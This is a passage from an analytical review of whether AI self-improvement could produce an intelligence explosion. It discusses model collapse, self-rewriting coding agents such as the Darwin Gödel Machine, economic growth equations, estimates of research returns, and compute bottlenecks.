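The first two limits may be very far away. Exact calculation is impractical for most realistic problems, so AI systems use approximations, which better algorithms could improve a great deal. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, use a simple example to show how much difference computation can make when the data stay the same. In a list of 1,024 positions, one holds a 1 and the rest hold zeros, so the full list contains ten bits of information about where the 1 is. A program that has time to read only a quarter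 of the list gets about 2.8 bits on average, one that can read half gets 5.5, and a faster program that reads the whole list gets all ten. No program can get more than ten, so Benthall is right that there is a limit, but a program may start well below it.

The obvious objection is that an AI could gather more data and design faster hardware. Benthall largely concedes this. He says a self-improving system would need both, and that they depend on its environment as well as its intelligence. If they became harder to obtain as the system improved, recalcitrance would rise and growth could become linear. But he doesn't show that they would become harder to obtain, and he says his argument is not decisive. The argument does succeed against a machine that tries to become superintelligent by thinking harder about the data it already has.

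How much an AI can gain from new data also depends on how long each test takes. In simulations for *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, a perfect searcher needed about 9 units of time in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one, where each test took a hundred times as long. The two problems also differed in other ways. An AI that improves software can often test a change quickly, but one that designs chips has to wait for somebody to make them.

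### Models trained on their own output

Zenil and colleagues explain why a language model cannot train a better one on its own output, however much it produces, without some other source of guidance. Standard training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text it sees. If all the text comes from an older model, the best possible new model gives every piece of text exactly the same probability as the older one did.

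When a new model is trained on an old model's text, the expected training loss is H(Q) + D(Q‖R), where Q is the old model's probabilities and R is the new model's. The first term measures the randomness of the old model's text, which the new model cannot change. The second measures how far R differs from Q and is zero only when the two are identical, so perfect training produces a copy of the old model.

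Real training uses a limited sample, so the copy is imperfect and may be worse than the original. Suppose a model gives an unusual answer with a probability of one in a thousand. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of missing it. If the sample misses it and the next model only reproduces the sample's frequencies, neither that model nor its successors can ever give the answer. Zenil and colleagues use a measure of diversity equivalent to the chance that two random outputs differ. With samples of 1,000, this chance falls by 0.1% per generation on average and halves after about 693 generations.

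Researchers call this kind of degeneration "model collapse". Zenil and colleagues stress that their calculation covers only a simple process in which each generation completely replaces the data from the last. Other studies have found that developers can prevent the damage by keeping the old data or correcting the new data before using it.

Even a shrinking share of outside data may be enough to bring an AI close to its outside source. Suppose outside data makes up half of the mixture in the first round, then a third, then a quarter, and so on. After 99 rounds, only 1% of the original difference between the AI and the source remains, although the outside share has fallen to about 1%. If the share shrinks faster, from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth, half of the difference never disappears. In this setup, the AI can only get closer to its outside source. If that source is human writing,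 the process may make the AI write more like humans, but it gives no reason to expect the AI to surpass them.

To do better than its source, an AI needs a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. A Go program can produce all its own training games because the rules of Go determine who won. An AI mathematician can write its own proofs if a reliable program checks them, and an AI programmer can test its code and time how fast it runs. In these cases, the AI may generate almost all the data itself, but it relies on something external to judge the results.

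An intelligence explosion would require judging whether changes are improvements in many areas, including some where nobody has a good test. Zenil and colleagues consider those areas the difficult case. A fixed test covers only a bounded task, so a system that keeps expanding its abilities must also improve its tests. If the same family of models proposes the changes and judges them, its scores may rise merely because its proposals and judgments become more consistent with each other.

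They claim in their paper's subtitle that self-improvement and the singularity are not near "without symbolic model synthesis". They use this term to mean building and testing explicit structures such as programs, equations or causal models. They include neural networks that do this, and say that leading developers have already adopted such methods. Their argument is therefore strong against a model that only imitates itself, but much weaker against current AI development.

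### Programs that rewrite their own code

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine is, at least in a limited form, the kind of program that Yampolskiy could not find in 2015. It starts with one AI programmer, made up of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The language model never changes. In each round, the system picks a programmer from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen programmer studies records of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version and archives it if it can still edit code.

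After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks in existing software projects, up from 20% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the programmers had given themselves more precise editing tools and had learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

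Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gains depended on the particular language model or set of tasks.

| Test | Original version | Best evolved version |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, original model | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
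| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Every change carried over to some extent, so the programs had not merely learned the answers to one test. But the amount varied widely, and the version that evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 percentage points on SWE-bench.

In the comparison most relevant to Good's argument, the original programmer made all the changes, so improved versions never made improvements themselves. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off, and the full system did better. This suggests that the later versions were better at making improvements. In another comparison, the system kept only its latest version, and one bad change then made further progress harder. With the archive, it could return to older versions. The line of versions that led to the best SWE-bench programmer included two temporary falls in performance.

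The system depended on people to supply the language model and the tests, and to fix the rules for choosing which version to change next. The tests were the outside signal that Mahoney had excluded. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could retrain its own language model, but they did not try this because of the cost. A single run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks. They also leave open whether the system would keep improving in a longer run. With a fixed model, it may eventually level off, as the compiler did, once the surrounding code makes full use of what the model can do.

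Other systems let the AI change more of the process. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and an earlier system called Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. Letting an AI edit the improvement procedure addresses the objection that people wrote it, but the AI still needs some way to tell whether its edits helped.

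Zhang and colleagues assumed that a better programmer would also be better at improving itself, since self-improvement in their system is a programming task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a later paper by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, casts doubt on this. It reports a mismatch between a version's score on programming tests and its potential for further self-improvement, so a high-scoring version may have weak descendants. Walsh's distinction between skill at a task and the ability to improve applies here, even though both seem to require the same skill.

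Wang and colleagues respond by judging a version partly by all its descendants. This is closer to what Chalmers's argument requires, because proportionality concerns what a system can create, not how well it performs. But it is harder to measure, because the descendants have to exist before anyone can test them.

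## Whether AI research can outpace its own diminishing returns

Economists have a standard equation for modeling research that gets harder as it advances. With one substitution, the equation gives the exact condition under which a growing workforce of AI researchers outpaces the rising difficulty. The condition depends on a single ratio, which several groups have tried to estimate from the history of software.

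### Jones's equation with AI as the workforce

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating each other's work or losing time to coordination. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5.

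The exponent β (beta), which is greater than 0, makes ideas harder to find as technology advances. The growth rate of technology is dA/dt divided by A, or δL^λA^(−β). If β is 1, the growth rate for a team of fixed size halves every time the technology doubles. A fixed team therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because the population had too. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) found that the growth rate had risen over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people. Better technology supported more people, who had more ideas.

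Software could give AI researchers a much faster version of this loop. In the recent models that Ord examines, AI already does research as well as people, and A stands for its efficiency, meaning how much research labour it supplies per unit of computing power. With computing power C, the workforce is L = CA. Suppose a company's computers can run 10,000 automated researchers. If a software improvement halves the computation each of them needs, the same computers can run 20,000. Putting CA in place of L gives

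dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so as A rises, growth speeds up if the returns ratio, λ/β, is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research input. If it is above 1, doubling the workforce more than doubles efficiency, which more than doubles the workforce again.

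A ratio above 1 is compatible with steeply diminishing returns. Research effort on computer chips doubled a little over four times while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, which implies a ratio of about 5. Chip progress did not explode, because people did most of the research and their numbers didn't grow in step with chip progress. Chan and colleagues note that better chips did power better tools for designing chips, so a feedback loop can exist for decades without causing explosive growth.

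These papers use r for different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1 + λ − β, whereas *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows Bloom and colleagues in using it for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values generally differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5.

### Three curves that start together

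Suppose efficiency starts at 1 and is growing at 100% a year, compounded continuously. The table gives its level under three values of the exponent.

| Years | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | No finite value |

With an exponent of 1, efficiency doubles every 8.3 months forever. With 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, so efficiency keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate. With 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and the intervals add up to exactly five years. Efficiency would therefore become infinite at five years, which is impossible, so the model must stop being accurate by then.

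After one year, the three curves differ by less than 25%, and measurements of AI progress are rarely accurate enough to detect a difference that small. After four years, the highest is 165 times the lowest.

The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth accelerates, but not how soon the acceleration matters. With a ratio of 1.5, the asymptote comes after five years if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, but after ten years if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, because the exponent is then only 1.1.

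### Estimates of the returns ratio

Nobody has data from a laboratory where AI does all the research, so economists estimate the ratio λ/β from years when people did it. They usually assume that efficiency, A, grew at a steady rate. Its growth rate, δL^λA^(−β), stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, where L is research input. The ratio λ/β then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

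In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) compared the pace of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. They found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, and concluded that automated research could accelerate even without more computing power. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) modelled the process in more detail in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, using a ratio based on computer vision.

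Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated the ratio for computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated it separately for vision and language models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these estimates with a new one that draws on data from both language models and vision.

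| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | Not given | 1–4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models and vision | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

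These estimates seem to offer at most mild support for acceleration. Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values on both sides of 1, and the studies are not independent. Both Forethought reports draw heavily on the same earlier estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, and computer vision recurs across the estimates because it has convenient data. The range for language models, the most relevant case, lies entirely above 1, yet Ho and Whitfill themselves regard the evidence for increasing returns as highly uncertain. They think the debate rests on weak data and misspecified models, and they want researchers to run experiments designed to settle it.

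A commenter on their article doubted even that. He suggested studying the real tasks that AI would have to take over, and whether AI systems are getting better at learning from little data or learning on the job. This would test the assumption, built into L = CA, that AI can do the research at all, though it would not produce a returns ratio.

The assumption of steady growth is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring research returns without steady growth as an open problem. If the number of researchers has recently begun to grow much faster, efficiency growth may still be catching up, in which case dividing it by the growth in researchers will give too low a ratio.

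### How fast algorithms improve

Most of the disagreement is about the numerator, the pace of algorithmic progress. The loop depends on inference efficiency, or how much computation a trained model needs for a given piece of work, because that determines how many automated researchers a company can run. Many studies instead measure training efficiency, or how much computation it takes to produce a model of a given quality.

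Tadepalli combines four estimates. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of using models that anyone can download to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After they removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the cost fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Tadepalli gives this estimate half the weight because it is the only one of the four that concerns inference, but it relies on few models over a short period.

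The other half is divided equally among three studies of training. Ho and colleagues (2024) examined 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found a halving time of nine months in image classification. Both confidence intervals are wide, and the one for images runs from 4 to 25 months.

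The third training study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), is the outlier. They retrained older types of model with and without specific innovations, and extrapolated the differences to the largest models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. But a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, leaving a factor of only about 2.6, or 9% a year, from changes that would help a model of any size.

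In a software-only explosion, computing power stays fixed. Part of the historical gain may have come from running known algorithms at larger scales, and that part would stop. Discarding the whole 2,700-fold gain would still be wrong, because an automated researcher with a large fixed supply of computing power could discover a new method that works especially well at that scale. The useful rate probably lies between the two extremes, but they are very far apart.

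Tadepalli's weighted average is a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year, equivalent to about a 2.5-fold improvement annually. Research staff at leading AI companies have grown at a continuous rate of about 0.86 a year, or roughly 2.4-fold annually. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives his ratio of 1.07. The ratio would have been about 1.36 if he had used only the inference study, and about 0.1 if he had used only the scale-independent gains.

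The denominator is about as uncertain. Research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow by only about 23% a year, and dividing by that rate would raise the ratio to about 4.4. If the computing power used for experiments counts as a research input alongside staff, total input grows faster and the ratio falls to 0.8. Most of the staff figures also start in late 2022, while the training studies go back to 2012, so the periods don't match.

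Two other attempts to separate the effects of algorithms and computing power don't resolve the dispute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues combined many tests into one index of capability and attributed slightly more than half of its recent growth to software. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated algorithmic progress at a continuous growth rate of 1.27 a year, but with an interval from 0.67 to 3.61. Efficiency would roughly double each year at the low end of that interval and rise 37-fold each year at the high end.

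Falling prices can exaggerate progress even more. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Companies achieved some of this by spending more on training to make models cheaper to run. If the supply of computing power were fixed, that extra training would leave less for other work.

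### What a ratio near 1 leaves open

Tadepalli's range, from 0.45 to 2.52, implies very different outcomes. Suppose again that efficiency starts out growing at 100% a year, and that researchers never duplicate effort, so λ is 1. At 0.45, efficiency is only about four times its starting level after four years. At the central value of 1.07, growth accelerates slowly and reaches the asymptote after 15 years. At 2.52, it reaches the asymptote after 20 months. Further studies of the same kind could narrow the range, but if the true value is close to 1, even a small remaining error could leave it unclear whether the value is above or below 1.

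A ratio below 1 wouldn't necessarily mean slow progress. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do the research by itself, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Suppose efficiency is growing 100% a year when the workforce suddenly grows a hundredfold, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.7. The larger workforce makes growth ten times faster at first, but it slows from then on because the ratio is only about 0.71. Even so, efficiency rises 243-fold in the first year, which would have taken ten years without the extra researchers. Growth takes four and a half years to fall back to 100% a year, and by then efficiency has risen 100,000-fold.

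These numbers hold only if nothing except the difficulty of finding ideas slows the work. Even so, the example shows that less depends on the ratio than many people suppose. A single large increase in the workforce could compress years of progress into months, as Chan and colleagues' definition of an explosion requires, without the continuing acceleration that Thorstad's definition requires.

### Feedback from outside software

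All these calculations hold computing power fixed and cover only software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive, and adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the loops exceeds the diminishing returns. Software could therefore have a ratio below 1 and still contribute to explosive growth if better chips or larger budgets made up the difference.

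In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors brings the model to its asymptote within six years. That timing is only as reliable as the trends and assumed equations behind it, but the 5% is notably small. The extra feedback loops have a much larger effect than a modest improvement in any one estimate of the software ratio could.

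Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts rough probabilities on a similar view. It gives software about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration alone, better chip technology about 65%, and greater chip production about 80%. These estimates are judgements by some of the same people. Surveyed AI researchers were less confident, with a median probability of 20% for explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

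Progress could also accelerate across the industry even if no company could accelerate it alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and includes several research groups that share their improvements. If each company's discoveries help its rivals, the group's progress can be self-amplifying even when no single company's is. In the same model, rising difficulty can later end the acceleration. A company that measured only its own returns could therefore miss an industry-wide acceleration, and one whose progress did accelerate could mistake a temporary phase for a permanent change.

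### Other growth equations

Ord has a more basic objection to this literature. Its models raise the level of technology, A, to a constant power, which is convenient, but nothing guarantees that AI research follows such a rule. These equations allow growth that is at most exponential or growth that reaches infinity in finite time, but nothing in between. Ord shows that this gap results from the choice of equation.

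He replaces the power with any function, so that dA/dt = f(A). The time needed for a small gain in A is the gain divided by f(A), so the time needed to pass every finite level is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If the integral is finite, the curve has an asymptote. For the exponent of 1.2 in the worked example, the integral is 5, which is why the asymptote came at year five. If f(A) is A log A, growth is faster than any exponential, but the integral is infinite, so there is no asymptote.

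If A researchers benefit a little from each other's work, each could contribute in proportion to log A, making total progress proportional to A log A. Ord acknowledges that this is a narrow case, since duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push growth below this rate. The gap becomes much wider once a model includes the time each cycle of the loop takes.

Growth without an asymptote can be faster for years than growth with one. If efficiency followed A log A and started at 100% a year, it would rise almost 600-fold in two years and by a factor of about 10²³ in four. The curve with an exponent of 1.2, which has an asymptote at the end of year five, rises only 3,125-fold in four years. It overtakes the other curve about 25 millionths of a second before the asymptote. For anyone worried about how fast AI might improve, growth in the years before an asymptote matters more than whether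 there is one.

Growth towards an asymptote is also harder to recognise than the simple model suggests. Rising growth rates always lead to an asymptote in that model, but they need not in general. Suppose a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. It would grow about 1,300-fold in a year but have no asymptote at any date.

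Ord's most damaging point for the estimates is that returns measured over a finite range cannot settle what happens beyond it. If the exponent were 1.2 until efficiency had risen a thousandfold, and 0.8 from then on, progress would match the curve with the asymptote perfectly for the first three years and nine months, and then the growth rate would begin to fall. Returns could also improve after a discouraging start. Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He recommends also looking at how the exponent has changed, but few of the published estimates could show this, because the data barely support a single average.

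### More copies or better researchers

In the standard model, the quantity that explodes, A, is efficiency rather than intelligence, so the model describes a growing population of AI researchers who are all as good as the first. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He regards it as a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more effective. But Good's loop, in which intelligent machines design more intelligent ones, still has no model.

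The lower bound also depends on AI being able to do all the research. If some of the work still requires people, more copies of the AI may not help much. Tadepalli points out that in the standard model, enough weaker researchers can replace any stronger one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

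His own model divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of computing power. The tasks depend on one another, so slow progress on some slows the research as a whole. In his main case, if AI could do half the tasks, even unlimited computing power would raise research output to only about six times what people achieve alone. If it could do 90% of them, the limit would be about 370 times.

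A software explosion therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve. Unless capability improves, the tasks that still need humans hold back progress. But if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the automated workforce never grows. The condition for efficiency is the familiar one, a returns ratio above 1. The equivalent ratio for capability measures how quickly the limit set by human tasks rises as research input grows.

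Tadepalli estimates the capability ratio using METR's time horizon, which doubled about every 131 days from 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to computing power. He then uses the times that skilled people took on METR's tasks to estimate how research work is divided between short and long tasks. On his central figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The resulting capability ratio is 3.45, well above 1.

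This part of the estimate rests on little evidence. Only 15 of the tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5, so the figures for the longest tasks are extrapolated. Real research also includes projects that take months, and it seldom has the clear scope and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. Nobody has measured how easily progress on one research task makes up for a lack of progress on another, so Tadepalli uses a value from models of the wider economy. If no substitution were possible, the capability ratio would fall to about 1.35, still above 1 but much closer to it.

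Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a plausible range. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The comparison between the conditions is more reliable. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, and learning its true rate of growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

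Tadepalli's model treats an AI that surpasses the best people at choosing research directions only as more efficient at that task. He accepts that this excludes an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, and that a world with no human tasks left would need a different model. The model also uses computing power only to run the automated researchers. In practice, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and he considers a shortage of it there one of the biggest potential obstacles to a software explosion.

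## Bottlenecks and the time each round of improvement takes

A returns ratio above 1 leads to acceleration only if extra researchers always have something useful to do. But they may have to wait for an experiment, a training run or a new chip factory, and adding more or smarter researchers might not shorten the wait.

### Work that stays slow

Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, argues that a single part that is hard to improve can slow down a whole process. If a tenth of an algorithm's work can't run faster, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast, however much the rest improves.

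Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days of the work 100 times as fast. That part now takes 0.9 days, but the other ten days of work remain. The project therefore takes 10.9 days, about nine times as fast as before. Making the AI even faster at those tasks could save at most another 0.9 days.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies it to people who work with AI, also mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law. People with faster machines often take on a bigger job instead of finishing the old one sooner. If the project still ran for 100 days, the AI could do 9,000 days' worth of its part of the work alongside the same ten days of slow work, or about 90 times as much in total. But when experiments are the slow part, the extra work is useful only if a hundred times as much thinking gets more out of the same number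 of experiments.

Thorstad expects bottlenecks in both software and hardware. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, and some of these may already be close to the best possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of low-level code that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so its efficiency can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. The paper therefore predicts "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves some parts of model training until the other parts account for nearly all the cost. If two parts cost the same and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half.

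Thorstad points out that hardware depends on mining materials, building factories and generating power. He finds it implausible that all these processes could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Thorstad argues that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he says it would halt an intelligence explosion. The arithmetic supports only the weaker claim. A ninefold speed-up fits nine years of progress into one, which is an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, though not by Thorstad's, which requires growth to keep accelerating. The maximum speed-up also rises as the slow share of the work shrinks. If AI learns to do half of the remaining tenth, the maximum doubles from 10 to 20, and if only 1% stays slow, it is 100. Chan and colleagues report indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly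 enough.

### Shortages and structural limits

Chalmers left it unclear whether a lack of resources counts as a structural obstacle. A simple test is whether the bottleneck would remain if the designers had all the money, chips and energy they wanted.

By this test, the limit on chip manufacture is mostly a shortage. New factories cost billions of dollars, and more money would build more of them. Companies already use revenue from AI to buy more chips, which helps them build better AI. But this takes years, so it would help little during a software explosion that lasted months. Some limits on chips would remain even with unlimited money. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that chips overheat if too much energy flows through them. These limits are structural for silicon, although another kind of hardware might avoid them.

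Data are harder to classify. Companies can pay human experts to demonstrate a task, but they can't pay anyone to demonstrate it better than the best human. In a 2026 article on data bottlenecks, Forethought accepts that an AI above the human level will have to make its own high-quality data and that this will slow it down. The AI will also have no textbooks, blog posts or code to learn from when it invents a new technique. But Forethought expects the slowdown to be about the same at every step. If three rounds that would have taken eight, four and two months each take 50% longer, they take 12, six and three months, and progress still accelerates. This argument fails if the slowdown grows, for example because each new technique is harder to learn than the last.

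Limits on parallel work are structural because they would remain however many researchers and chips a company had. Suppose answering a question takes ten week-long experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. The answer takes ten weeks whether ten or ten million researchers work on it. More chips would let the company run many such sequences at once, but only faster chips or shorter experiments would speed up any one sequence.

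Large teams also have to coordinate. Under Brooks's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* also uses, communication overhead grows with the square of a team's size, because the number of pairs does. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500. Copies of an AI could probably work together in much larger numbers than people, since they start with the same knowledge and can share code and results instantly. But they may also have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

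In Jones's equation, the exponent λ makes each extra researcher less useful, but a company could still reach any research speed by adding enough of them. If there is in fact a limit on speed, the outcome also depends on how quickly better technology raises that limit. The returns ratio still determines whether growth accelerates if the limit rises as fast as the number of automated researchers, but if it rises more slowly, acceleration may take longer or give way to steady exponential growth. There is hardly any evidence on how fast the limit rises.

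### Whether thinking can replace computing power

Researchers use thinking to come up with ideas and computing power to test them. If a company gains a million automated researchers but no more chips, its progress depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%.

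A taxi firm that has more drivers than cars gains little by hiring another driver, so the elasticity of substitution between drivers and cars is close to zero. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are called complements. If the amount of one is fixed, output has a ceiling no matter how much of the other the firm adds. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are called substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

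Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a software explosion with a fixed supply of chips. If σ is above 1, growth accelerates when the returns ratio is above 1, the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, the ratio must be higher, for example above 2 when thinking and computing power have equal weight in research. If σ is below 1, growth can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. But then a fixed number of human researchers could have started an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

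One study estimated σ by measuring how much more computing power per employee AI companies used as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. It used data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and the computing power used for training at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The dataset has 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

The table gives the elasticity under two versions of the analysis, with several checks. In the baseline version, the input researchers need is computing power. In the "frontier experiments" version, it is the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models.

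| Data | Computing power | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the baseline version of the model, thinking can easily replace computing power. In the version based on frontier experiments, the main estimate of the elasticity of substitution is −0.10. The model doesn't allow values below zero, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that thinking can hardly replace frontier experiments.

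The results point in opposite directions because computing power became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. As chips got cheaper relative to wages, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, which is how buyers behave when two things are good substitutes and one gets cheaper. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Measured by the cost of those experiments, companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't replace it with labor.

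Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The baseline version has somewhat better data, but if it were correct, the estimate should not change when the size of training runs is taken into account, and it changes completely.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Both results could be wrong if the true ratio changed a lot over time, though a different constant ratio would not affect them. This is a particular problem for the frontier version,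 because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments each company could run never changed.

Whitfill and Wu say that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the baseline estimate fell to 0.89, which indicates complements rather than substitutes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both co-authored, calls their findings inconclusive.

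### How high the ceiling would be

An elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on the speed of research, but the ceiling might be very high. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates the ceiling by asking how much faster AI software could improve if a company had unlimited thinking but no additional chips. He assumes that thinking and computing power have equal weight.

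| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

When the elasticity is close to 1, small differences in it greatly change the maximum speed of research. Whitfill and Wu's figure of 0.89 would put that maximum at more than 300 times the current speed. Research could therefore be "bottlenecked" in the economist's sense and still make centuries of progress in a year, at least until ideas became too hard to find.

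Davidson was replying to Epoch AI, which had pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that level, research could never go more than about six times as fast as today. Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research:

- Factory data usually cover changes of about twofold in the amount of labour per unit of capital, while a software explosion would involve changes of many thousandfold.
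- The factory estimates measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best.
- Over longer periods, firms find new ways to use a plentiful input, and estimates of the elasticity rise. Automated researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks.
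- Some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, may not need large experiments.

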